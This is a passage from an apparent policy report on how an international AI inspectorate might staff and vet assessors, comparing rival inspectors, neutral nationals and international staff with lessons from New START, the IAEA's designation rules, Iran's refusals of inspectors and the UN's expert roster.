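If each assessor independently has a probability *d* of being disloyal, the chance that at least one of a file's *n* readers is disloyal is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The table uses 5 per cent for *d* and, for comparison, the 1 per cent assumed earlier. Neither figure comes from data. The last column concerns mistakes and is based on each reader having a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw in the test.

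| Readers | At least one disloyal, if 5% are | At least one disloyal, if 1% are | Somebody notices the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 26% | 6% | 88% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 51% |

Cutting the readers from 60 to six greatly reduces the risk, but one in four is still high for a file that could get somebody killed. At 5 per cent per reader, even two readers leave a risk of about one in ten.

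The benefit also applies to each file, not to the inspectorate as a whole. If ten files each had six readers of their own, all 60 assessors would read something, and the chance that at least one file reached a disloyal reader would still be 95 per cent. On average, between two and three files would reach one, whereas if everyone read everything, a single disloyal assessor would see all ten.

The assumption of independence could easily be wrong. If 5 per cent of the 60 assessors are disloyal, that is three people, and one member state might have placed all three as agents. Any team that included a national of that state would then have a disloyal reader, and no other team would. The inspectorate would not know which state's nationals to leave out.

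### What fewer readers cost

A small group is more likely to miss a mistake. In the table, cutting the readers from 20 to six lowers the risk of a disloyal reader by 38 percentage points and the chance of catching the flaw by 12. Cutting them from six to two lowers the risk by 17 points and the chance of catching the flaw by 37. On these guesses, six is sensible and two is too few, although a file that mattered only to one informant's safety might justify two.

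A small group is also easier to sway. If three of the four attack specialists lean towards A, they can outvote the fourth, and nobody else is allowed to check the outputs to see who was right.

Under the US executive order that made the benchmark for hacking abilities secret, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside party with the right expertise able to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, act as outside assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

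The public can check even less. In a letter, Senator Budd raised reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to hand over key documents on its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them.

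The inspectorate's members would be in a similar position, since they might have to decide on sanctions against B without seeing the evidence. The inspectorate could publish its questions, its methods and the number of assessors who disagreed, while keeping the outputs and the intelligence closed. It could also appoint three reviewers who took no part in the test to read the whole file. On the 5 per cent assumption, adding them would raise the chance that at least one reader is disloyal from 26 to 37 per cent.

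## Choosing between rival inspectors, neutral nationals and international staff

If only six people may read the most dangerous parts of a file, the inspectorate has to decide who will supply them. A and B could inspect each other. The other members could supply assessors from countries with no stake in the dispute. Or the inspectorate could hire its own staff, who promise not to take orders from any government.

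*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Where a treaty had two parties, they inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members relied on an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. This is partly because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and partly because an accused state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. The AI inspectorate fits neither pattern well, since it has 22 members but its most serious dispute is between two of them.

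The two kinds of inspection also serve different purposes. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) contrasts the IAEA's checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian with arms control, where each party judges for itself whether the other is complying. AI researchers who borrow from nuclear history often conflate the two. A's government might be satisfied with its own inspectors' findings, but the twenty other members, whom A wants to act against B, would need stronger evidence than A's word.

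### Letting the rivals inspect each other

Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, argue for rival inspectors in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. Under their plan, which they call whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the leading AI companies in each other's countries. They could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search company data for signs of a violation. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could use existing monitoring systems.

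The plan is meant to police a slowdown in AI development, but the same access would settle much of the power-grid case. A's inspectors would already be inside B's company when the complaint arose, so 30 days would be plenty of time. A would not have to show its informant's reports to anyone outside its own government, because its inspectors could inspect the places he had identified. They would also need to inspect many other places, so that B's police could not work out from their route what A already knew.

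The obvious drawback is that B would open its best company to its main competitor. Choussat and Khoja reply that the competitor can get most of the secrets anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on the company's messaging system. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce staff, hack the network or hide spyware in hardware before delivery. If a country raced ahead, its rival would soon have its methods, so inspection would reveal little more.

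This is only partly convincing. An inspector could legally read the entire code base and ask engineers about it, whereas a spy usually gets fragments, risks prison and can't ask what they mean. Choussat and Khoja do not list the weights among the things inspectors would read, but inspectors would learn from logs and messages how the company guards the weights, which would help anyone planning to steal them. A rival's methods would be less useful during a slowdown, because the agreement would limit what either country could do with them, but each side would keep what it had learned if the agreement collapsed. The AI inspectorate is in an even worse position, because its members have banned only one kind of system and their companies still compete on everything else.

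The reply also covers only company secrets. If A's inspectors read working attack programs at B's company, A's government could use them to attack power grids, including those of the twenty other members.

Rival companies within one country have struggled to agree on much less than inspecting each other's hazardous evidence. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

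### What New START inspectors could see

Choussat and Khoja argue that if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. The most recent treaty of that kind was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Its inspectors worked openly for their governments. The Americans came from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, and Russia had to assume they would tell American intelligence whatever they noticed. The treaty limited what inspectors could notice, so neither side needed the other's inspectors to be neutral.

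Each side could make up to 18 visits a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts exposed its front end, with covers over the warheads. The inspectors could count the covered objects but could not see their exact shape. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The inspectors learned how many warheads the missile carried but almost nothing about how the warheads worked.

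An earlier treaty, the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, kept inspectors at a similar distance. Thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, watched every truck that left the gate.

These checks worked because both sides agreed on what a missile or a warhead was. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors took physical measurements, which trained experts could compare with objective standards. There is no equivalent way yet to detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Whole-lab inspection tries to solve this by showing inspectors nearly everything, whereas they saw very little under New START. The nuclear precedent therefore supports letting a rival's inspectors examine something narrow, but it is little help in deciding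 whether to give them access to a whole company.

Researchers are trying to build an AI equivalent of the covered warhead, so that inspectors can test a model without seeing its weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used confidential computing to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The setup hid the weights from AVERI and the questions from Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. But AVERI and Google were cooperating, and sceptics of a slowdown warn that a hostile government might extract keys from the chips or flip bits with a laser. Choussat and Khoja do not claim that today's tools could withstand such attacks, and would send people instead. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from the same history, listing secure,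 privacy-preserving methods among the preparations needed before inspecting AI hardware.

Rivals can also easily stop inspecting each other, as happened under New START. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

China has never joined a nuclear treaty of this type with the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* describes China's long-held secrecy about its arsenal and its desire for multilateral arms control. Toda Peace Institute's *China’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* adds that this preference for multilateral arms control makes China less willing to join smaller initiatives outside the UN. An inspectorate with 22 members might therefore appeal to Beijing more than a bilateral exchange of inspectors,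 although the Toda Peace Institute notes that China's general principles include no verification commitments.

### A draft treaty with two sets of inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a more detailed plan in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that combines a shared organisation with inspectors from both rivals. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the organisation's Executive Council. The Council would oversee a technical body and have the power to appoint and recall its director-general.

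Under the draft, anyone planning a training run of more than 10²² arithmetic operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. Both countries could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations and interview researchers under the supervision of each researcher's home state.

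The draft protects information mainly through rules on handling it. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices from the training site. The technical body's staff could see all the training code and data, but only under supervision and with a log of their access. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, might have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. Inspectors who visited a suspected site would give the Council only information relevant to the treaty.

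Another clause undoes much of this by requiring the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received or generated, without filtering. If a Chinese company sent it a training method, the American government would get the method too. The clause also conflicts with the draft's whistleblower protections, so negotiators would have to write an exception. If A's informant had gone to the technical body instead of to A, the body would have had to keep his identity secret but also send his report to B's government.

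Scher and colleagues believe that both governments will insist on judging the evidence themselves. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. Accepting the risk of leaks makes sense if the alternative may be human extinction, but it is harder to justify for an inspectorate that investigates one complaint at a time.

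The draft also gives each rival several ways to block an inspection. The Council would have to agree unanimously before inspectors could visit a suspected site, so China could veto a visit to a Chinese data centre. Once the Council had agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but both the inspected state and the state that requested the visit would have to approve the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter rule, under which members may not refuse such a visit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever requested one.

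In that later paper, Scher treats the design of the inspecting body as mainly a political question and leaves it open. He suggests that human inspectors could see less if an AI system read a company's code and reported only whether it broke the rules. Someone would still have to make sure that the system reviewed the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. It describes oversight-based verification as one of three complementary approaches, along with proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Oversight presumably relies mainly on people and institutions, and the other two on mathematical evidence and equipment. If the three are complementary, human assessors would not have to do all the verification, but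 they would still be needed as the technology improved. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. Their co-operation suggests that experts on both sides will at least discuss outside oversight, though it doesn't commit either government.

Dong puts more emphasis on proof in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre. Dong favours tests that third parties can repeat, and cryptography that shows an outsider what happened without revealing the weights or data. Neither method would help anyone decide whether to believe A's informant.

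### Can a passport make an assessor neutral?

The armistice that ended the fighting in Korea in 1953 barred both sides from bringing in additional troops and weapons, and created a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. "Neutral" meant only that a country's forces had not fought in Korea. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland. The North Korean and Chinese commanders chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both communist states in the Soviet bloc. The four countries sent military officers, and each pair supplied half of every inspection team.

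The commission often split two against two. Swedish and Swiss officers complained that the North obstructed inspections with help from their Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues. South Korea's government accused the Poles and Czechoslovaks of spying, and crowds demonstrated against the inspectors. In 1956 the UN Command made the teams leave the South, and inspections ended throughout Korea. A much reduced commission remains at the border. North Korea forced out the Czechs in 1993 and the Poles in 1995, after both countries had abandoned communism.

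Poland and Czechoslovakia were hardly neutral, so the case shows what may happen if each side picks its own neutrals, not that neutral assessors always fail. A country's position can also change while its people are still in post, as Sweden's did. It was outside both alliances in 1953 and joined NATO in 2024.

The AI inspectorate could require both A and B to accept each neutral country, but the list might be very short. Neither the United States nor China seems to have said which countries' AI experts it would accept. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea have strong AI researchers but are American allies. India has many engineers but has a border dispute with China. Switzerland has excellent technical universities and is not in NATO, but it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, which may make China doubt its neutrality.

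Singapore may be the most promising candidate. It has close ties with both powers, and its AI Safety Institute has run an evaluation with its own private questions, according to MINT Research. But American warships use its naval base, and with about six million people, it can't staff an inspectorate alone.

Most of the leading experts work for American or Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 people credited with six leading models. Of these, 2,164 had worked on models from three American companies and 544 on models from three Chinese companies, although some of Google's staff are in London. Neutral countries could probably supply enough inspectors, because an inspectorate needs only dozens of people and they have to be able to test models rather than build them. But many of the best candidates will have studied or worked in A or B, or will hope to.

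Excluding A's and B's nationals from cases between the two would still leave few assessors to choose from. Suppose they hold half of the 20 posts with the strictest vetting, because most of the experts come from those two countries. Ten assessors would remain for the six most sensitive places in the power-grid case. If four of those ten were biologists or nuclear specialists, the other six would all have to be available and, between them, have all the skills the case required.

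### What a promise of sole loyalty adds

Article 100 of the UN Charter requires UN staff to take instructions only from the organisation, a duty that is separate from their nationality. The officers in Korea came from neutral countries but served in those countries' armed forces. A Swiss assessor employed by the inspectorate would also come from a neutral country, but would not work for its government.

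The promise gives an assessor a good reason to refuse when her ministry calls with questions, because she could lose her job for answering them. The inspectorate could dismiss someone for taking instructions without proving that the contact had changed a finding. It could also apply one rule to all 22 nationalities, which would be less insulting than declaring some untrustworthy. Other states would have more reason to believe a finding from people whom neither A nor B could openly command.

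An oath can't guarantee that the assessor will keep it, as the Soviet officials at the UN showed. An honest assessor could still come under pressure from her home state. She may also sincerely believe its version of events, which an oath wouldn't correct.

A promise to ignore governments doesn't stop companies from influencing inspectors either. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years' service, and it already loses experienced people as a result. If the AI inspectorate had a similar limit, many assessors would think about their next job while still in post, and the best-paid offers might come from companies whose models they had tested.

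### Comparing the answers

| | Rival inspectors | Shared body with American and Chinese inspectors | Neutral nationals | International staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | Company secrets reach the rival, but each state keeps its own intelligence | Both governments receive everything | Neither rival sees the other's files, unless a neutral leaks them | Depends on which nationals read the file |
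| **Expertise** | Very good | Very good | Limited, especially for small countries | Potentially good, but pay is a problem |
| **Speed** | Fastest, if inspectors are already on site | Fast until one side objects | Slow unless both sides have approved the people beforehand | Fast if the body has vetted them beforehand |
| **Credibility with other states** | Low, since the accuser is also the judge | High if the rivals agree, low if they don't | High if both sides accepted the country | Fairly high, if members believe the staff are independent |
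| **Who can block** | The inspected state | Either rival | Either rival, by rejecting the country | The inspected state, by refusing access |

International staff are probably the best choice for the power-grid case, with nationals of A and B barred from seeing the informant's reports and the attack programs. Using the rivals' own inspectors would be faster, but one side would learn the other's secrets and the remaining members would get two conflicting accounts. If the inspectorate could not hire enough staff, neutral officials lent by their governments would be a reasonable second choice, though each government would have some influence over the officials it lent.

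Rival inspectors would still be useful for narrow checks that resemble counting warheads. Engineers from A and B could watch together as a computer calculated the fingerprint of the model's weights. They would learn almost nothing about the model, and neither government could easily claim later that the inspectorate had tested the wrong model. The computer scientist Mark Daley has suggested going further and using a panel that both sides trust.

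B could refuse to let assessors into the data centre under any of these arrangements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector, and they would let unusual computing activity trigger one automatically. Smaller members would then not have to accuse B. B could still refuse entry, but it would find it harder to justify turning away assessors from uninvolved countries than assessors from A.

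## Recruiting permanent inspectors and letting states refuse them

An inspectorate that hires its own staff still has to get them into B's data centre, and B will want a say in who comes. The IAEA has dealt with this problem for decades. Its inspectors are employees from many countries, and a state can turn down any of them without giving a reason, so the inspected state does some of the vetting itself.

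### How an IAEA inspector gets into a country

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Their agreements with the IAEA follow a model text from 1972 called INFCIRC/153, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. An inspector gets into a country in five steps, which the IAEA calls designation:

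1. The IAEA recruits the inspector as a member of its own staff.
2. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, approves the person as an inspector.
3. The Director General writes to the state with the person's name, nationality, qualifications and grade.
4. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. If it objects, the IAEA must propose somebody else.
5. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action".

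A state can also object to an inspector it accepted years ago. INFCIRC/153 does not define how many refusals count as "repeated", or what action would be appropriate. The Board can call on the state to co-operate and can report it to the UN Security Council, but it can't force the state to admit an inspector.

INFCIRC/153 gives the state 30 days to answer but does not specify what happens if it never does. The Additional Protocol treats an inspector as accepted unless the state objects within three months. In its *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the IAEA prefers this approach and warns that slow answers and refusals can disrupt inspections.

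A state can also accept an inspector and then fail to issue a visa. INFCIRC/153 requires only that states issue visas "as quickly as possible", while the Additional Protocol requires them to do so within a month and to make the visas valid for repeated visits over at least a year.

Once inspectors arrive, the state may have its own officials accompany them, but it may not search their documents or equipment. Its best protection against an inspector it suspects of spying is to refuse that person entry.

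### Checks on recruits and rules on secrecy

The designation rules do not mention a security clearance or a background investigation. A government learns an inspector's name and some details of her career, and must find out anything else itself. The rules also do not specify how thoroughly the IAEA investigates a recruit's past or whether it asks her home state for a clearance. A compulsory clearance would let each home state decide which of its citizens could become inspectors, and would do little to reassure a rival state.

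The rules cover in much more detail what inspectors may do with the secrets they learn. Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids staff to take instructions from outside or to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA to pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except to staff who need it for their duties (the need-to-know rule) and to the Board, which may receive specific details where the IAEA needs to share them to do its job.

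A state can also ask inspectors to study its most sensitive designs on its own premises, so that no copy goes to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. The AI inspectorate would similarly leave B's weights on the company's server.

The Additional Protocol also requires the IAEA to have a system for protecting secrets, which the Board approves and reviews from time to time. The system must cover the handling of information, staff members' conditions of employment and what happens after a breach. The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) is a letter in which Iran's ambassador lists these rules and then complains about how the IAEA applies them. It dates the Board's approval to March 1997 and quotes a staff regulation under which the duty of secrecy continues after someone leaves.

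### Refusal as a form of vetting

The right to refuse inspectors works between hostile states because neither has to share its intelligence about them. Suppose state A's intelligence service learns from a source in state B that a Swiss inspector once worked for B's intelligence service. A could not show the inspectorate its evidence without endangering the source, but it can refuse the inspector without giving a reason. Ordinary vetting would probably miss the inspector's past, since neither the inspectorate nor the Swiss authorities would know what A knows.

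However, a state uses this right to protect itself and has no reason to protect others. B would accept its own agent as an inspector, or an assessor likely to bias a finding in its favour, and might not care about one likely to leak A's secrets to a newspaper. Refusal is therefore mainly a defence against espionage, and only against espionage that harms the refusing state.

A state can also use refusal to get rid of good inspectors. Because it gives no reason, outsiders can't tell whether it fears a spy or an expert who asks awkward questions. An inspector who has spent ten years learning how one country's plants work might hesitate to ask a question that could end her access to them.

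Even an honest refusal causes a delay, because the IAEA has to propose a replacement and the state gets another 30 days to answer. If the refused inspector has a rare skill, the replacement may not be able to do the same work.

### Iran's disputes over people

Iran's safeguards agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), has the same rules on secrecy and the designation of inspectors as INFCIRC/153, and Iran has tested both.

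Iran's 2021 complaint was mostly about documents. It objected that the IAEA's reports contained unnecessary detail, such as quantities of nuclear material in grams, and that Western media obtained them before the Board had met. More than 1,000 people, including former staff of national missions whose accounts were still active, could read the reports on a website for member states. Iran had raised similar concerns in 2005, when it asked the IAEA to bear in mind that somebody might attack Iranian nuclear sites.

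Only one of the four main points in Iran's complaint concerned staff, and it was mostly about former staff. Iran asked the IAEA to investigate Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards, but the letter did not say what he had disclosed. The letter also suggested a commission like the OPCW's to settle confidentiality disputes.

Stricter vetting or more refusals would have dealt with very little of this. A state cannot refuse a retired official, or a diplomat from another country who forwards a report to a journalist. The AI inspectorate would face the same problem if it sent detailed reports to all 22 members, because its sixty vetted assessors would be sharing secrets with many more officials whom it had not vetted.

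In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, shortly after removing another. The IAEA (2023) said they were among its most experienced experts, with unique knowledge of enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors or, if taken further, in bombs. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*, Director General Rafael Grossi said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors working in Iran.

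Iran removed the inspectors in retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, its foreign ministry said, according to The Jordan Times. By that account, the inspectors' own conduct had nothing to do with their removal.

Grossi condemned the decision but conceded that it was "formally permitted", according to Iran International. Two months later he still called it a "very serious blow", in Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). The Danish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement*, made to the Board by a group of states, complained that Iran had removed experienced inspectors and also denied visas to IAEA officials.

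The IAEA's Board called on Iran in June 2024 to reverse the withdrawals. That November, more than a year after the agency lost its experts, Iran agreed only to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors.

The episode shows that a state with an unlimited right of refusal can remove the inspectors who understand its programme best, and that referral to a political board is a slow remedy. It does not show how often this happens, because Iran's relations with the IAEA are unusually bad and refusals that cause no trouble rarely make the news.

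### Iran's disputes over access

Since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has refused to let any IAEA inspector into the bombed sites, whatever the inspector's nationality or record.

Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend co-operation with the IAEA. Grossi replied that a domestic decision did not change Iran's duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as UN News (2025) reported. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran took no steps to carry it out and ended the agreement after the Board passed a critical resolution in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

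Inspectors could still return to facilities that the bombing had not damaged, and according to Newsday they had visited each one at least once by February 2026. Access shrank after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

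The IAEA has therefore been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since the first bombing. The stock was 440.9 kilograms before then, possibly enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that the IAEA does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Its inspectors were due to see the plant for the first time on the day the bombing began.

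Iran argues that it cannot discuss resuming inspections while the American president is threatening further attacks. It also wants an agreed protocol for inspecting damaged sites in wartime, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), a report by Iranian state outlet PressTV.

The IAEA replies that it can return at short notice, and has suggested that Iran start with gradual, technical steps. In September, four Western governments argued that Iran had no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out and could not suspend its obligations (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). They repeated the demand for access at the Board's November meeting, and by the end of that month Iran had rejected it again (ANI, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli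 Strikes*, 2026).

Replacing one inspector with another would not settle this dispute. Better vetting would settle it only if Iran's real worry were that inspectors would help its enemies choose targets.

Some Iranian officials do say something like that, but mostly about Grossi. In June 2025 they accused him of helping to justify the bombing with a biased report. He answered that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. On 6 November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said that Grossi had in effect become an enemy and was "relaying information" to Iran's other enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) says that the IAEA did not immediately respond, and gives no evidence for the charge. The bombing of sites that inspectors knew well is not evidence either, because Israel and the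 United States have capable intelligence services of their own.

The right to refuse inspectors doesn't help a state that distrusts Grossi, because he runs the IAEA and signs its reports from Vienna. B would have the same problem with the AI inspectorate if it distrusted the director or whoever drafted the finding.

Iran also wrote to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed the need for confidentiality. The offer may not be aimed at inspectors, but its maximum is more than 150 years' salary for the best-paid inspectors, by the estimates given earlier. An inspector could have passed any background investigation before the offer existed.

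### Refusal rights for 60 assessors

Suppose that B now accuses a company in A of building a model that can disable power grids. As before, the inspectorate needs a team of 14. Suppose also that nationals of A and B hold 26 of the 60 posts, including ten of the 20 with the strictest vetting. If all 26 sit out the case, 34 assessors remain.

If A has an unlimited right of refusal, it can refuse all 34. It can also stop the most important test more discreetly, by refusing one attack specialist and calling it a routine objection, because the test needs four and only four of the 34 are attack specialists. The inspectorate could refer the matter to its 22 members, but A is one of them, and the 30 days would probably run out while they argued.

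American courts limit a similar right to refuse jurors. In most federal trials for serious crimes, the prosecution can dismiss six potential jurors without giving a reason and the defence can dismiss ten. After that, a lawyer has to persuade the judge that a juror is unfit. The inspectorate could likewise let each state refuse a few inspectors without giving a reason, then require reasons for any more.

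A limit on the total number of refusals would not be enough. If State A had six free refusals, it could use them on all four attack specialists and both intelligence specialists. The inspectorate would still have 28 assessors, but none of them could read the most dangerous evidence. Iran's withdrawals in 2023 did similar damage because they removed inspectors who knew about enrichment. The limit should therefore apply separately to each kind of specialist.

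B would also need to be able to refuse some inspectors. At the IAEA, only the inspected state can refuse an inspector, which makes sense when nearly all the secrets are its own. Here, B would be handing over its informant's reports and would want to keep them from anyone it suspected of working for A. The table shows the effect of letting A and B each refuse one person in every group.

| Group | Team for this case | Current staff | Current staff after refusals | Revised staff | Revised staff after refusals |
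|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack specialists | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Intelligence specialists | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Engineers | 2 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Analysts | 6 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Biologists and nuclear specialists | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** | **34** | **24** | **34** | **24** |

Both versions leave 24 assessors, but only the revised staff can handle the case, with one attack specialist and one intelligence specialist to spare in case somebody is ill. The inspectorate would have to replace six engineers and analysts with specialists from countries other than A and B, which would raise the number of people given the strictest vetting from 20 to 26. The most dangerous parts of each file would still have only six readers.

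Finding six more such people would be hard because so many of the experts come from A and B. The table also shows that only two people would be left to judge a complaint about a biological model, so the inspectorate would probably have to call in temporary experts.

The timing of refusals matters as much as their number. States should accept or refuse each assessor when the inspectorate hires them, before anyone has made a complaint. During an investigation, the IAEA's 30-day response period would take up all the available time, and the Additional Protocol's three months would be far too long. If a state has not objected within 30 days of being notified of a hire, the inspectorate should treat the assessor as accepted, and the state should immediately issue a multiple-entry visa.

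From the time a complaint arrives until the case is over, neither side should be able to refuse an inspector without giving a reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, under which a state can object to inspectors at other times but can't remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection.

State A might discover halfway through a case that an assessor was spying for state B. It could then give its evidence to the inspectorate's director, who could suspend the assessor. If A preferred to protect its source, it would have to accept the risk or face accusations of obstruction.

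The inspectorate must also stop refusals from building up over the years. A state that has used its one refusal in a group should have to readmit that person before it can refuse somebody else. Meanwhile, the refused assessor could still work on cases in other countries.

Limited refusals are a fairly weak form of vetting. Suppose that one of the seven attack specialists is an agent placed by B, with a passport from a third country, and that the inspectorate picks its team of four by lot. With no refusals, the agent has a 57 per cent chance of a place. If A and B can each refuse one specialist, B will refuse an honest one. If A has an even chance of identifying the agent, the agent's chance of a place falls to 40 per cent. If A guesses at random, it rises to 69 per cent, because B has removed one of the agent's competitors.

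Refusals therefore help states with good intelligence about the assessors. A and B may have it, but most of the smaller members will not. Taking away B's right to refuse attack specialists would remove its advantage, but B might then withhold its most sensitive evidence.

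## Using expert rosters nominated by states for rapid investigations

If A and B each used their one free refusal, the inspectorate would have two people left to judge a complaint about a biological model. It could hire more biologists, but they might wait years for a case. The alternative is a roster, a standing list of experts who keep their ordinary jobs but have agreed to work for the inspectorate for a month at short notice. To meet its 30-day deadline, the inspectorate has to vet them before a complaint arrives, as it does its own staff, and get their employers to agree in advance to release them.

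The United Nations has kept a roster since the 1980s for investigating reports of chemical and biological attacks. The General Assembly set up the Secretary-General's Mechanism in 1987. It is not a standing body and has no inspectors of its own, according to *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which maintains the roster. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto the investigation. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) counts this independence among the Mechanism's major strengths. The OPCW now handles most chemical cases, so UNODA prepares mainly for biological ones, though the Mechanism has never investigated a biological attack.

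### From nomination to report

The procedure comes from the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989). A government that nominates an expert tells the UN her field, current job, education, field experience, languages and citizenship, and how quickly and for how long she could serve. It does not have to report her debts, her financial interests or whether anyone has ever investigated her background. Bulgaria's nominations in 1989 included six chemists and doctors, all colonels or majors.

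States also nominate expert consultants, senior specialists who advise the Secretary-General. The consultants help judge the experts' qualifications and put teams together, but the procedure leaves any loyalty checks to the nominating government.

By July 2026 the roster had 649 qualified experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). Jakob and colleagues give a regional breakdown for November 2024, when the number of experts was similar.

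| Region | Qualified experts | States that nominated them | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 111 | 8 | 7 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 133 | 16 | 21 |
| Eastern Europe | 96 | 15 | 16 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 47 | 7 | 1 |
| Western Europe and other states | 250 | 19 | 47 |
| **Total** | **637** | **65** | **92** |

About two-thirds of UN member states had nominated no qualified experts. Western Europe and its associated states supplied 39 per cent of the experts and half the laboratories. Africa's 111 experts came from only eight countries.

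UNODA keeps the names and nationalities of the experts on its roster secret, partly because some governments insist on it. Secrecy makes it harder for an intelligence service to find and recruit the experts, but it also prevents other governments from warning the UN that a nominee is a spy. The AI inspectorate could not copy this, because A and B have to see the names to refuse any.

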